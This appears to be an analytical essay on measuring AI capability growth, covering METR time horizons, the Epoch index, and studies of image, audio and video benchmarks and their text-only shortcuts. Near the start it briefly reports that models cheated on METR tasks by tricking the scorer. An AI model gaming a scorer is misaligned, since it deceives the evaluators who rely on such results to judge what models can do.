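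METR has run out of tasks that are long enough to measure the most capable models. Since May 2026, it has included a notice on its graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the curve can hardly distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, and results on a few long tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because METR must decide whether to count a run that satisfied the scorer by a trick as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at three different values depending on how it scored cheating.

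METR extended the graph in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, so the trend continued past the old ceiling. For tasks this long, though, the graph depends more on estimates of how long people would take.

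*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can easily multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but once that part is a third of the total, it can at most triple without a bigger budget. This reasoning is sound, but it largely leaves out how much models will gain from better methods or from AI that helps with the research.

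One recent result is well ahead of forecasts. Models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's Astra without it and puts the 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because Astra succeeds at almost all of their tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 2028 forecast.

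### An index that doesn't run out of tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids METR's ceiling by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. When the best models master one benchmark, harder ones can still separate them. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

Some forecasters convert the index into time horizons. Their rule of thumb, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A doubling every four months would then mean a rise of about 15 points a year. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applied this kind of conversion to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models can complete tasks of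 30 to 40 hours. The conversion assumes that the old relationship still holds for tasks beyond the range where METR trusts its measurements.

Anthropic's version of the index also provides the most dramatic recent sign of acceleration. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside the company in the autumn of 2026 found that its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the five-point rule held, the same acceleration would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months.

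METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam objects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). For now, the measured rise in scores deserves more weight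 than any explanation of it.

### Growth on real work inside the companies

Naam mainly objects that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, using data the companies have published on their own research work. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons converted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

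Part of this gap comes from the definition of human time. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Slower growth would matter far more, and Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

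OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress at 50% reliability than at 80%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for work of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's formula to these figures, placing each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the fitted success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

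This is a crude fit through two points, and the 80% horizon is far outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents different work as they improved. But the fit suggests how Naam and the forecasters could both be partly right. Agents are succeeding at much longer tasks than in the spring, but still fail too often at short ones to work unsupervised. Forecasts about replacing professionals should therefore rely on the slower trend rather than the 50% trend, which suits forecasts about what agents can sometimes do.

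### Do other domains grow as fast?

In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks to estimate how fast AI abilities were rising in different domains, though its results are now dated. It used published scores and estimates of how long each task takes people. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, METR assumed the same slope of 0.6 as for software. On scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming, models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months.

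Agents' time horizons for using a computer through its screen, as people do, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but grew about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Self-driving improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. The length of a video clip hardly predicted how difficult questions about it were, so METR didn't rely on a time horizon there. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

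That is good evidence that progress extended beyond METR's own software tasks, but the sample is biased towards domains where progress is fast. Researchers like benchmarks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can train on such tasks most easily. Researchers may also tend to publish a benchmark just when models are about to improve at it. The choice of domain can also produce absurd results. Epoch AI cites a calculation by its colleague Tamay Besiroglu that a similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, even though they could do almost nothing else that people do.

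Growth in ability can also be hard to see when scores are low. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 2% to 4% on one kind of work and from 10% to 19% on another. Both gains roughly double the odds of success (from 0.020 to 0.042, and from 0.11 to 0.23), adding about 0.7 to the log-odds, even though the first is only 2 percentage points and the second is 9. A rise from 98% to 99% adds about the same amount. On METR's curve, a 0.7 increase in log-odds corresponds to a little over one doubling of the time horizon.

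If the horizon doubles every four months and the slope is 0.6, an agent that starts at 2% reaches 11% after one year and 43% after two. In percentage points, progress appears to accelerate in the second year, even though the underlying rate has not changed. This is a reason not to dismiss domains with low scores. The calculation is unreliable when the numbers are small, though, because on a set of 100 tasks a rise from 2% to 4% is only two more successes, which could easily be luck.

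More recent data from METR show that models' performance still depends heavily on the kind of work. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't judge any of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Even within research at one company, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users, according to TechRadar.

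### A steady rise or sudden jumps?

The broadest evidence comes from an MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of what people do at work and wrote up to two examples of each. They gave each example to five language models from a pool of 41, then asked people with experience of the job how a manager would rate the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

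Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Models released by mid-2024 reached 60% on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and those released by the third quarter of 2025 passed 70%.

Mertens and colleagues contrast two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually at short and long tasks together. A shallow slope in success rate against task length indicates a rising tide, and they found a very shallow one. A task ten times as long reduced the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points. When they applied the same analysis to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger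 models improved on smaller ones of the same age mostly on short tasks.

Errors in the estimated task times could flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the more likely explanation is that METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, are more deterministic than ordinary office work, which has many acceptable answers.

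A shallow slope makes the time horizon almost meaningless. A reduction of 0.27 for a tenfold increase in length is about 0.08 per doubling, far below the 0.25 that METR requires to calculate a benchmark's horizons. Mertens and colleagues find that task length at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's, but on such a flat curve a gain of about two percentage points in the success rate is enough for a doubling. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by eight to ten percentage points a year.

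The two patterns differ mainly in speed. On METR's curve, with a doubling every four months, an agent takes about two and a half years to go from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length. The rise from 60% to 70% in the MIT study adds about 0.35 to the log-odds each year, and at that pace going from 10% to 90% would take about 12 years. Even METR's pace leaves some warning, though not much for someone training for a new career.

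Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to project success rates by 2030 of 88% to 97% at the lowest usable standard, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's. For 90-minute tasks, the same trend would reach roughly 84% at the lowest standard by the end of 2027. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) contrasts this path with Amodei's prediction. The contrast is fair, because a model that produces barely usable work 84% of the time has not surpassed almost all humans.

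The projection could be too high or too low. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound, since computing power may not keep growing as fast. But their newest models date from 2025, before the acceleration that METR reports at Anthropic, so progress since then could be faster. The tasks were also easier than the jobs they came from. Screening removed tasks where a language model would save little time, every prompt contained all the information needed, and the models answered in at most 700 words without opening files or talking to anyone. The evaluators didn't compare the answers with anything a real worker had produced. Answers to architecture and engineering tasks passed 55% of the time, but a short written answer covers only part of what an architect does.

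### Does the slowest domain set the date?

METR argues that the date of broad automation probably depends on how fast AI improves at the last skills to be automated. Those skills matter much more to the claim that AI will surpass humans at "almost everything", the phrase Amodei used at Davos, than to the claim that it will do so in most domains. If AI surpasses people in 80 domains out of 100, it has surpassed them in most, however badly it does in the other 20.

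Differences between domains matter most within a single job. Suppose an architect's work requires writing specifications and checking drawings on a screen, and an agent's time horizon is 50 times shorter for the drawings. If both horizons double every four months, the agent will be as good with drawings in about two years as it is with specifications today. If the horizon for drawings doubles only every 20 months, about the rate METR found for self-driving, reaching that level will take more than nine years. So a low starting point delays automation much less than slow growth does, and forecasters should look first for necessary skills that are hardly improving.

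A weak skill can also improve suddenly. OSWorld, a paper introducing a benchmark of computer use, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. A developer could fix that problem without making the model any better at planning. Margondai and colleagues cite OSWorld as a benchmark on which the human advantage has since shrunk. They also find that when models have overtaken experts on well-defined tests, they have usually gone from far below the experts to above them in only one or two years. But that finding covers only tests on which models did overtake experts, so it is a poor guide to how fast they will improve in domains where they remain behind.

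Sometimes an agent can avoid the difficult skill, for example by sending a command directly to a program instead of using the mouse. Other obstacles have little to do with the length of the task. Epoch AI gives the example of email, which takes minutes to write but often depends on a conversation last week or on whether the sender wants the job. An agent with a longer time horizon still wouldn't have that information. A company could record its meetings and give the agent access to them, but then the date when agents can do this work depends on how quickly people reorganise how they work.

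Nobody has yet measured AI progress across a representative sample of domains, so we don't know in how many it is fast. METR noted in 2025 that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its nine benchmarks mostly leave out. The MIT study includes written tasks from both fields, and models produced usable answers to 56% of the management tasks and 65% of those for healthcare practitioners. The study did not test whether a model could calm a frightened patient or persuade two departments to cooperate.

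## What would show that AI understands images as well as people do?

Much of the work that written tests leave out is visual, such as examining a wound or reading an architect's plan. Frontier models do well on many tests with pictures, but a model can score well on some of these tests without being shown the pictures.

### How a picture gets into a language model

A language model turns each fragment of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. A multimodal model usually cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector too, with a signal that marks its position. It then processes the image and text vectors together. In each layer of the model, the vector for a word can take in information from the patches, so the vector for "door" in a question can draw on the part of the picture that shows a door.

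A vision-language model can use an image without first turning it into a caption. The image keeps its own positions throughout the model, which allowed researchers in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) to replace the stored values at those positions in every layer with values from another image, while leaving the values for the text unchanged.

Fine detail can still be lost early. For example, a building plan on an A1 sheet, scanned at 300 dots per inch, is about 9,900 pixels wide. Suppose a model shrinks it to 2,000 pixels wide and divides it into patches of 28 by 28 pixels (models differ, and these numbers are illustrative). A line a quarter of a millimetre thick shrinks from three pixels wide to just over half a pixel, so it fades into the background. Each patch covers about 12 millimetres of the sheet, or 1.2 metres of the building at a scale of 1:100. A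 whole door fits inside one patch, so a single vector has to encode where its hinges are and which way it opens. An agent can crop and enlarge the plan, but only if it recognises the need to.

A model may lose more information about an image when it starts to reason. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at how models explain their wrong answers to simple visual puzzles. People compare two shapes directly, but the models described them in words, such as a "shoulder" or a narrow neck, which were too coarse to tell similar pieces apart. When a model traced a line in words, it could switch to another line where the two crossed. This explanation of the errors is plausible, but it rests on what the models wrote, not on measurements of what happens inside them.

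"Understanding images" covers at least four abilities, and an architect reading the plan of a school needs them all. She recognises what the drawing shows, locates and counts things such as the doors on each corridor, reasons about space to work out whether a staircase will meet the floor above, and draws an expert conclusion about whether the children could get out in a fire. A model may be excellent at recognition and expert conclusions, where knowledge helps a lot, but poor at locating and counting things and at reasoning about space.

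### Right answers without the picture

The simplest check is to remove the images and see how far the scores fall. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell them anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores. In a separate test with 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, every frontier model described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time.

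The 70% to 80% includes lucky guesses, which makes the benchmarks look worse than they are. One of the six, MMMU-Pro, has 1,730 questions in 30 academic subjects. Asadi and colleagues used a version with four possible answers per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% with the images and 44.6% without them, which is 56 and about 20 points above guessing. The text alone therefore accounts for roughly a third of the model's score above guessing, and for more than half of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

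Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. Only 25% of MMMU-Pro remained, but this too is partly due to luck, because at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 58% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75³). Gemini 3 Pro still scored 72.8% on the remaining 428 questions when given the images. It had got all of them wrong from the text alone, so it must have used the images. On questions about microscope images, which have five options, the three models scored only 15% to 23% after the same filtering, about what guessing would give. A model can evidently use images well in one field and barely at all in another.

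A model can learn to do well on questions about images by using only clues in the text. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Beating radiologists on that benchmark is therefore almost no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

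Choosing better questions helps less than one might hope. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 diagnostic questions that clinicians agreed nobody should be able to answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%, so the original options had apparently helped give the answer away. The older GPT-4o usually declined to answer without the image, as a doctor should, and so scored only 3.4%.

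Swapping the image is a stricter test than removing it, because the text stays the same while the right answer changes. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a wrong answer correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a drop this large suggests that part of the original score came from familiar pairs of images and answers.

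Weaker models make more basic errors. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tests six open models, which anyone can download, on pictures where another object has replaced the one in the question. The models still answered that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases. Even when shown an original picture and an altered version together, models often still gave the answer that general knowledge would suggest in several of the domains in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026).

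A model may write that it is looking at an image again without doing so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests this by swapping the image partway through a model's reasoning and adding a sentence such as "let me take a second look at the image". The model has full access to the new image, but the more reasoning it has already written, the worse it re-examines the image. The decline is steepest in models trained to reason at length. An architect who wants such a model to double-check a drawing will probably get a better check in a new conversation.

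### How much do the shortcuts matter?

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan et al., 2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 widely used image benchmarks. It tested five of the smaller current models eight times on each question without the image, and removed the 40.7% of questions that the models got right too often. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the five models averaged 51.2% from text alone. *MMGist* also removed questions that nearly every model could answer with the image, and questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, which left 7,262 questions.

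The scores of 27 models fell by about 20% on average, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98). Asadi and colleagues found that the order changed on two of their three cleaned benchmarks, but they compared only three models, all strong. An old image benchmark can still show which of two very different models is better. But it is a poor guide to whether either one understands images as well as people do, because shortcuts in the text can raise every model's score.

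Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the cleaned set, averaging 66.8% across seven categories. It scored 82.3% on diagrams and printed text, 70.2% on expert knowledge and 40.4% on visual logic. The average doesn't measure how far the model is from human ability, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately removed the questions that models find easy and gave no human score for the rest.

Researchers can write questions that require the picture. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without images.

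### Expert knowledge and elementary vision

Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. On their own benchmark, BabyVision, the model's preview version scored 49.7%, while adults averaged 94.1%.

BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types, each with its own picture. Its makers took the types from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, and they discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered the whole set. The results for a few types, in per cent, show how uneven the models were:

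| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Count the blocks in a 3D pile | 100.0 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Imagine folded paper | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100.0 | 67.9 | 67.9 |

The models did best on questions that can be solved with a rule that can be put into words, such as "rotate by 90 degrees each time". There are few questions of each type, so the figures for each type are rough, but the overall gap of 44 points is far too large to be chance.

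The comparison with children is weaker. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children at one school, with 20 children at each of four ages. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds, but 20 points on this short test is only four puzzles. *KidVis* (2026) supports the general finding, reporting a substantial gap between 20 models and children aged six and seven on ten kinds of elementary task.

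The models may identify the answer but fail to put it into words. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking image generators to draw the solution on the picture. The best of three got 18.3% right, and none drew a correct route through a maze. This doesn't fully rule out the possibility, because the generators were not the models that had taken the written test.

Newer models have passed 49.7%, but what that shows depends on whether they trained on the same kinds of puzzle. The questions are public, and Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 training examples of the same kinds to study the effect of practice. A model that scores 90% after training on all 22 types has learned 22 skills, which is useful but much less than what people have. An adult can usually solve a new type of puzzle straight away.

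ZeroBench contains only visual puzzles that the frontier models of the time failed, so those models scored 0% by design. *ZeroBench* reports in its abstract that over the following year the best scores reached 19% if one correct answer in five attempts is enough, and 6% if all five must be correct. AnotherWrapper's *Zerobench Main Pass At 5* (2026), a website that collects published scores, lists 23% on the easier measure for the open model Kimi K3 in October 2026 and no scores for other models.

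Without a human baseline, the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary vision, because many people may also fail the puzzles that models fail. The difference between 19% and 6% is more informative, because it shows that for most of the puzzles a model solved at least once, it also gave wrong answers on other attempts. For someone who relies on a model to read a plan, the 6% is the more relevant figure, since it counts only the puzzles the model solved on every attempt.

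Tests of professional images fall between these two kinds, because reaching an expert conclusion depends on reading fine detail correctly. Chartography, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, covers survival curves, contour maps and other specialised charts. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 71.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (71%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (66.3%). The ranking only compares models with one another, so it can't show how close they are to specialists.

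Models are quickly getting better at seeing fine detail, at least in some tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small items on the screens of professional software, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for transcribing string quartet sheet music rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect copy. This task requires precise perception of position, because a note printed a millimetre higher is a different note. These are the company's own figures, and sheet music is easy to train on, since software can generate endless examples with the correct notes attached. Even so, such a large jump between two successive models makes it unlikely that patches permanently limit how much detail models can see.

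### Seeing in order to act

An agent that operates a computer through its screen has to see well enough to do useful work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following the company's rules, matching receipts to bank records, responding to an email that arrives during the work, and asking the user about an inconsistency. For each task, a scoring program checks the final result against an average of 27 points.

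The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on a version of the first OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Partial scores give credit for the parts of a task that an agent got right even if it never finished, so Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a closer comparison than 20.6%. Astra also ran on a later release of the benchmark, and only on the tasks that work without internet access. On that version, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, so Astra leads its closest listed rival by only 2.4 points.

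We can make a rough guess at how many tasks Astra finished. Opus 4.8 earned full credit on 20.6% of its tasks and scored 54.8% overall, so it averaged about 43% on the rest. If Astra also averaged 43% on its unfinished tasks, it completed about half of them all. If it averaged 60%, it completed about a third. Either would be a large advance on Opus 4.8, but a model that completes half the tasks would still be far from replacing the person who does them.

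It is less clear how well these scores measure vision. Some failures are plainly visual or spatial. One agent read the dimensions from an engineering drawing but built a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry. Another saw the button that closes a moving pop-up but clicked where it had been in the last screenshot, which is more a problem of timing than of sight. Most of the failures in *OSWorld 2.0* have other causes, such as forgetting a condition, guessing when the agent should have asked, or not checking the result. On the 45 tasks that demand visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2%, slightly above its 49.5% for all tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five points below its average.

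Agents can also complete tasks without looking at the screen much. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to programs. In about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) is built to combine typed commands with mouse clicks. When an agent works around the screen, its success is weak evidence that it can read one, though an employer may not care how an expense claim gets filed. These methods also don't help an agent interpret a paper plan or a photograph of a damp wall.

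METR's older estimate put AI's computer use about two years behind its software work, assuming that longer tasks are harder in both. That assumption holds only partly in OSWorld 2.0, where 44% of the tasks that should take a person under half an hour were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. These percentages imply a total of nine tasks, so they are only weak evidence that agents have trouble with things people do without thinking.

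### Evidence that would change the picture

The strongest evidence would be a model scoring as well as ordinary adults on a private test of elementary vision, with the same time limit for both. The types of puzzle would have to be new, and the model could have had no special training for them. New pictures for old types of puzzle would be much weaker evidence, because practice could explain the score. The model would also have to score no better than chance without the images, change its answers correctly when testers swapped them, and get the same picture right five times out of five about as often as people do. With 400 questions, luck would move a score near 94% by only about two points either way, so one well-run test could settle whether a model had caught up with adults on those puzzles.

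Testers should run the model both with and without tools. A model that writes a program to trace a line through a maze has solved the maze, but it may fail when no program exists to analyze what is in the picture.

A similar test for skilled work would give unpublished drawings, scans and charts to both the model and specialists in each field. If the model made serious errors no more often than the median specialist in ten such fields, including some with few training examples, it would be hard to attribute the result to shortcuts. That would be much stronger evidence than a record score on MMMU-Pro.

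The claim would be weaker if scores on published puzzles kept rising but the best models still scored only half as well as people on each new type of puzzle. It would also be weaker if models kept their answer after the picture had changed, or if agents that complete office tasks through code failed when they could use only the screen. Digital work includes visual tasks like following a drainpipe across a crowded plan, which architects do every day. If the best models still fail such tests late in 2027, with settings and tools chosen by their developers, it will be hard to argue that AI is superhuman at everything digital.

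## What would show that AI understands audio and video as well as people do?

A plan stays still while a model examines it, but much of what people see and hear at work is gone a second later. Suppose an architect presents a block of flats at a public hearing. A neighbour says "Oh, lovely" and means the opposite. Two objectors talk at once while a drill starts up outside, and the chairman points at a wall on the screen and asks who wants to keep it. Most people in the room would follow all of this, but even a perfect transcript would leave out the neighbour's tone and which wall the chairman meant.

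### What a transcript leaves out

Transcribing speech is only one part of understanding sound. A listener also hears the speaker's tone, keeps overlapping voices apart, recognises noises such as a drill, and follows music.

Some systems handle speech in two steps. One program transcribes it, and a language model then processes the transcript. The language model may infer from the context that a speaker is being sarcastic, but the transcript doesn't include the speaker's tone. The transcription program could add notes about tone and noises, but it would have to select what to note before anyone had asked a question. A model that takes in sound directly cuts the recording into short slices and turns each one into a vector, much as it does with the patches of an image, so the speaker's tone can still affect the answer.

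*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 5,305 questions about speech, sounds and music, with recordings of up to ten minutes. GPT-4o scored 35.3% when it worked from written transcripts and descriptions of the recordings, and the version that takes in audio scored 52.5%. Random guessing would score 23.4%. Better descriptions might narrow the gap, since the model that described the sounds and music itself scored only 51.7% on the benchmark.

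People averaged 77.9%, and the best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 59.2%. The gap varied widely (all figures in per cent):

| Kind of question | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o with written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 82.3 | 73.4 | 38.4 |
| Environmental sound | 78.2 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| Music | 70.5 | 64.9 | 40.6 |
| Direction of sounds and room acoustics | 88.2 | 36.3 | 9.5 |
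| Several recordings together | 79.8 | 21.2 | 24.7 |
| Questions asked aloud | 68.4 | 71.7 | 38.6 |

Gemini beat people only on the questions asked aloud, many of which test science or general knowledge. When given several recordings at once, it did slightly worse than guessing.

Newer results on MMAU-Pro are only a little higher. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) lists 62.6% for the open model Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, and *AudioRSI* (2026) reports 37.9% on the questions with several recordings. Both compare their models with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so the remaining 15-point gap with human performance may be smaller for today's frontier models.

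*MuLA-Bench* (2026) tests more recent models and separates questions about what was said from questions about how it sounded. On long recordings in several languages, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.1% when the evidence was in the words and 55.3% when it was in the sound. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1% and 26.6%, a gap similar to what we might expect from a system that mostly reads a transcript. The newer model's gain on sound was about three times its gain on words, measured in log-odds, so this weakness is shrinking quickly.

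Averages can hide such differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from 44% to 92% on the separate hearing abilities tested in *RAIL* (2026). On MMAU, an older benchmark of roughly ten-second clips, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives 82.2% for its own model and 81.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who saw only those two scores might think that models had nearly mastered listening.

### Does the model need the sound?

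Audio benchmarks need the same check as image benchmarks. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the recordings with noise, the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, so it had clearly been using the sound. Audio Flamingo 3 fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%, keeping about 84% of its score above guessing without the relevant audio. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the questions contain few clues in the text. The text-only models they tried support this, scoring no more than 33%, but the Audio Flamingo 3 result is hard to reconcile with it.

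Rewording the questions also affected scores. When Kumar and colleagues had a language model rephrase them, two audio models gained about four to five points on the same recordings.

### Live conversation

These scores come from tests on recordings, which don't react to the listener, so they don't measure whether a model can hold a conversation. In a conversation, a model would have to tell a pause from the end of a sentence, stop when someone interrupts, and notice that a caller has become upset. Kumar and colleagues found that working out who is speaking and when speakers take turns was among the three weakest skills of the models they analysed. They left real-time listening to later work.

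The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says that its model clearly beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on VoiceBench, a test of spoken dialogue. This comparison comes from the model's developer and includes no human score. A better test would connect callers to either a person or a model without telling them which, then compare how often they got what they needed and how often they had to repeat themselves.

### What happens between the frames

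Most models receive a video as *frames*, still pictures taken from it at intervals, often one per second. A film usually has 24 or more frames a second, so at that rate the model gets about 4% of them. If a model can take only 32 frames from an hour of video, they are nearly two minutes apart, compared with seven seconds for 512 frames.

If someone shakes a cup exactly twice a second, a video sampled at one frame per second shows the hand in the same position every time, so the cup appears to be still. If two events happen between the same two frames, a model can't see which came first. Causes are even harder to see, because a ball may touch a glass for only a few hundredths of a second. A model that sees the glass standing in one frame and broken in the next has to guess what happened from its general knowledge.

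Showing a model more frames of a video helps, but only up to a point. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short clips that differ only in their timing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% at one frame per second, 56.2% at five and 49.7% at ten. People scored 98.2%, so missing frames can explain only a small part of the gap between the model and people.

### An hour of video and three questions

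A high score on long videos is weak evidence that a model can follow long events. METR checked whether longer videos were harder in Video-MME, a benchmark that Epoch AI's *Video-MME* describes as 900 videos with 2,700 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that at this rate its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, which is not a believable estimate of how long an event the model could follow.

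Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also measured how much footage a viewer needs to answer it. It ran a small OpenAI model on CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the relevant parts. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero.

METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. A question about the colour of a car in the last scene is about equally easy after five minutes or 50 once the viewer has found the scene, and a person can skip straight to it. Answering three such questions about an hour of video is therefore weak evidence of having followed it. Following a video of a hearing, for example, means keeping track of who objected to what, whether anyone changed their mind, and which drawing they were discussing at the time.

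### Shuffled frames and single frames

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 115 video benchmarks for shortcuts. On 35 of them, simple methods that used no frames scored almost as well as a good model that had the video. Across the 51 benchmarks where they tested timing, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when given only a tenth of the video. As with the image benchmarks, lucky guesses inflate both figures.

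Of the benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% could be beaten without any visual input, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that the increase is because language models now help write the questions and answers.

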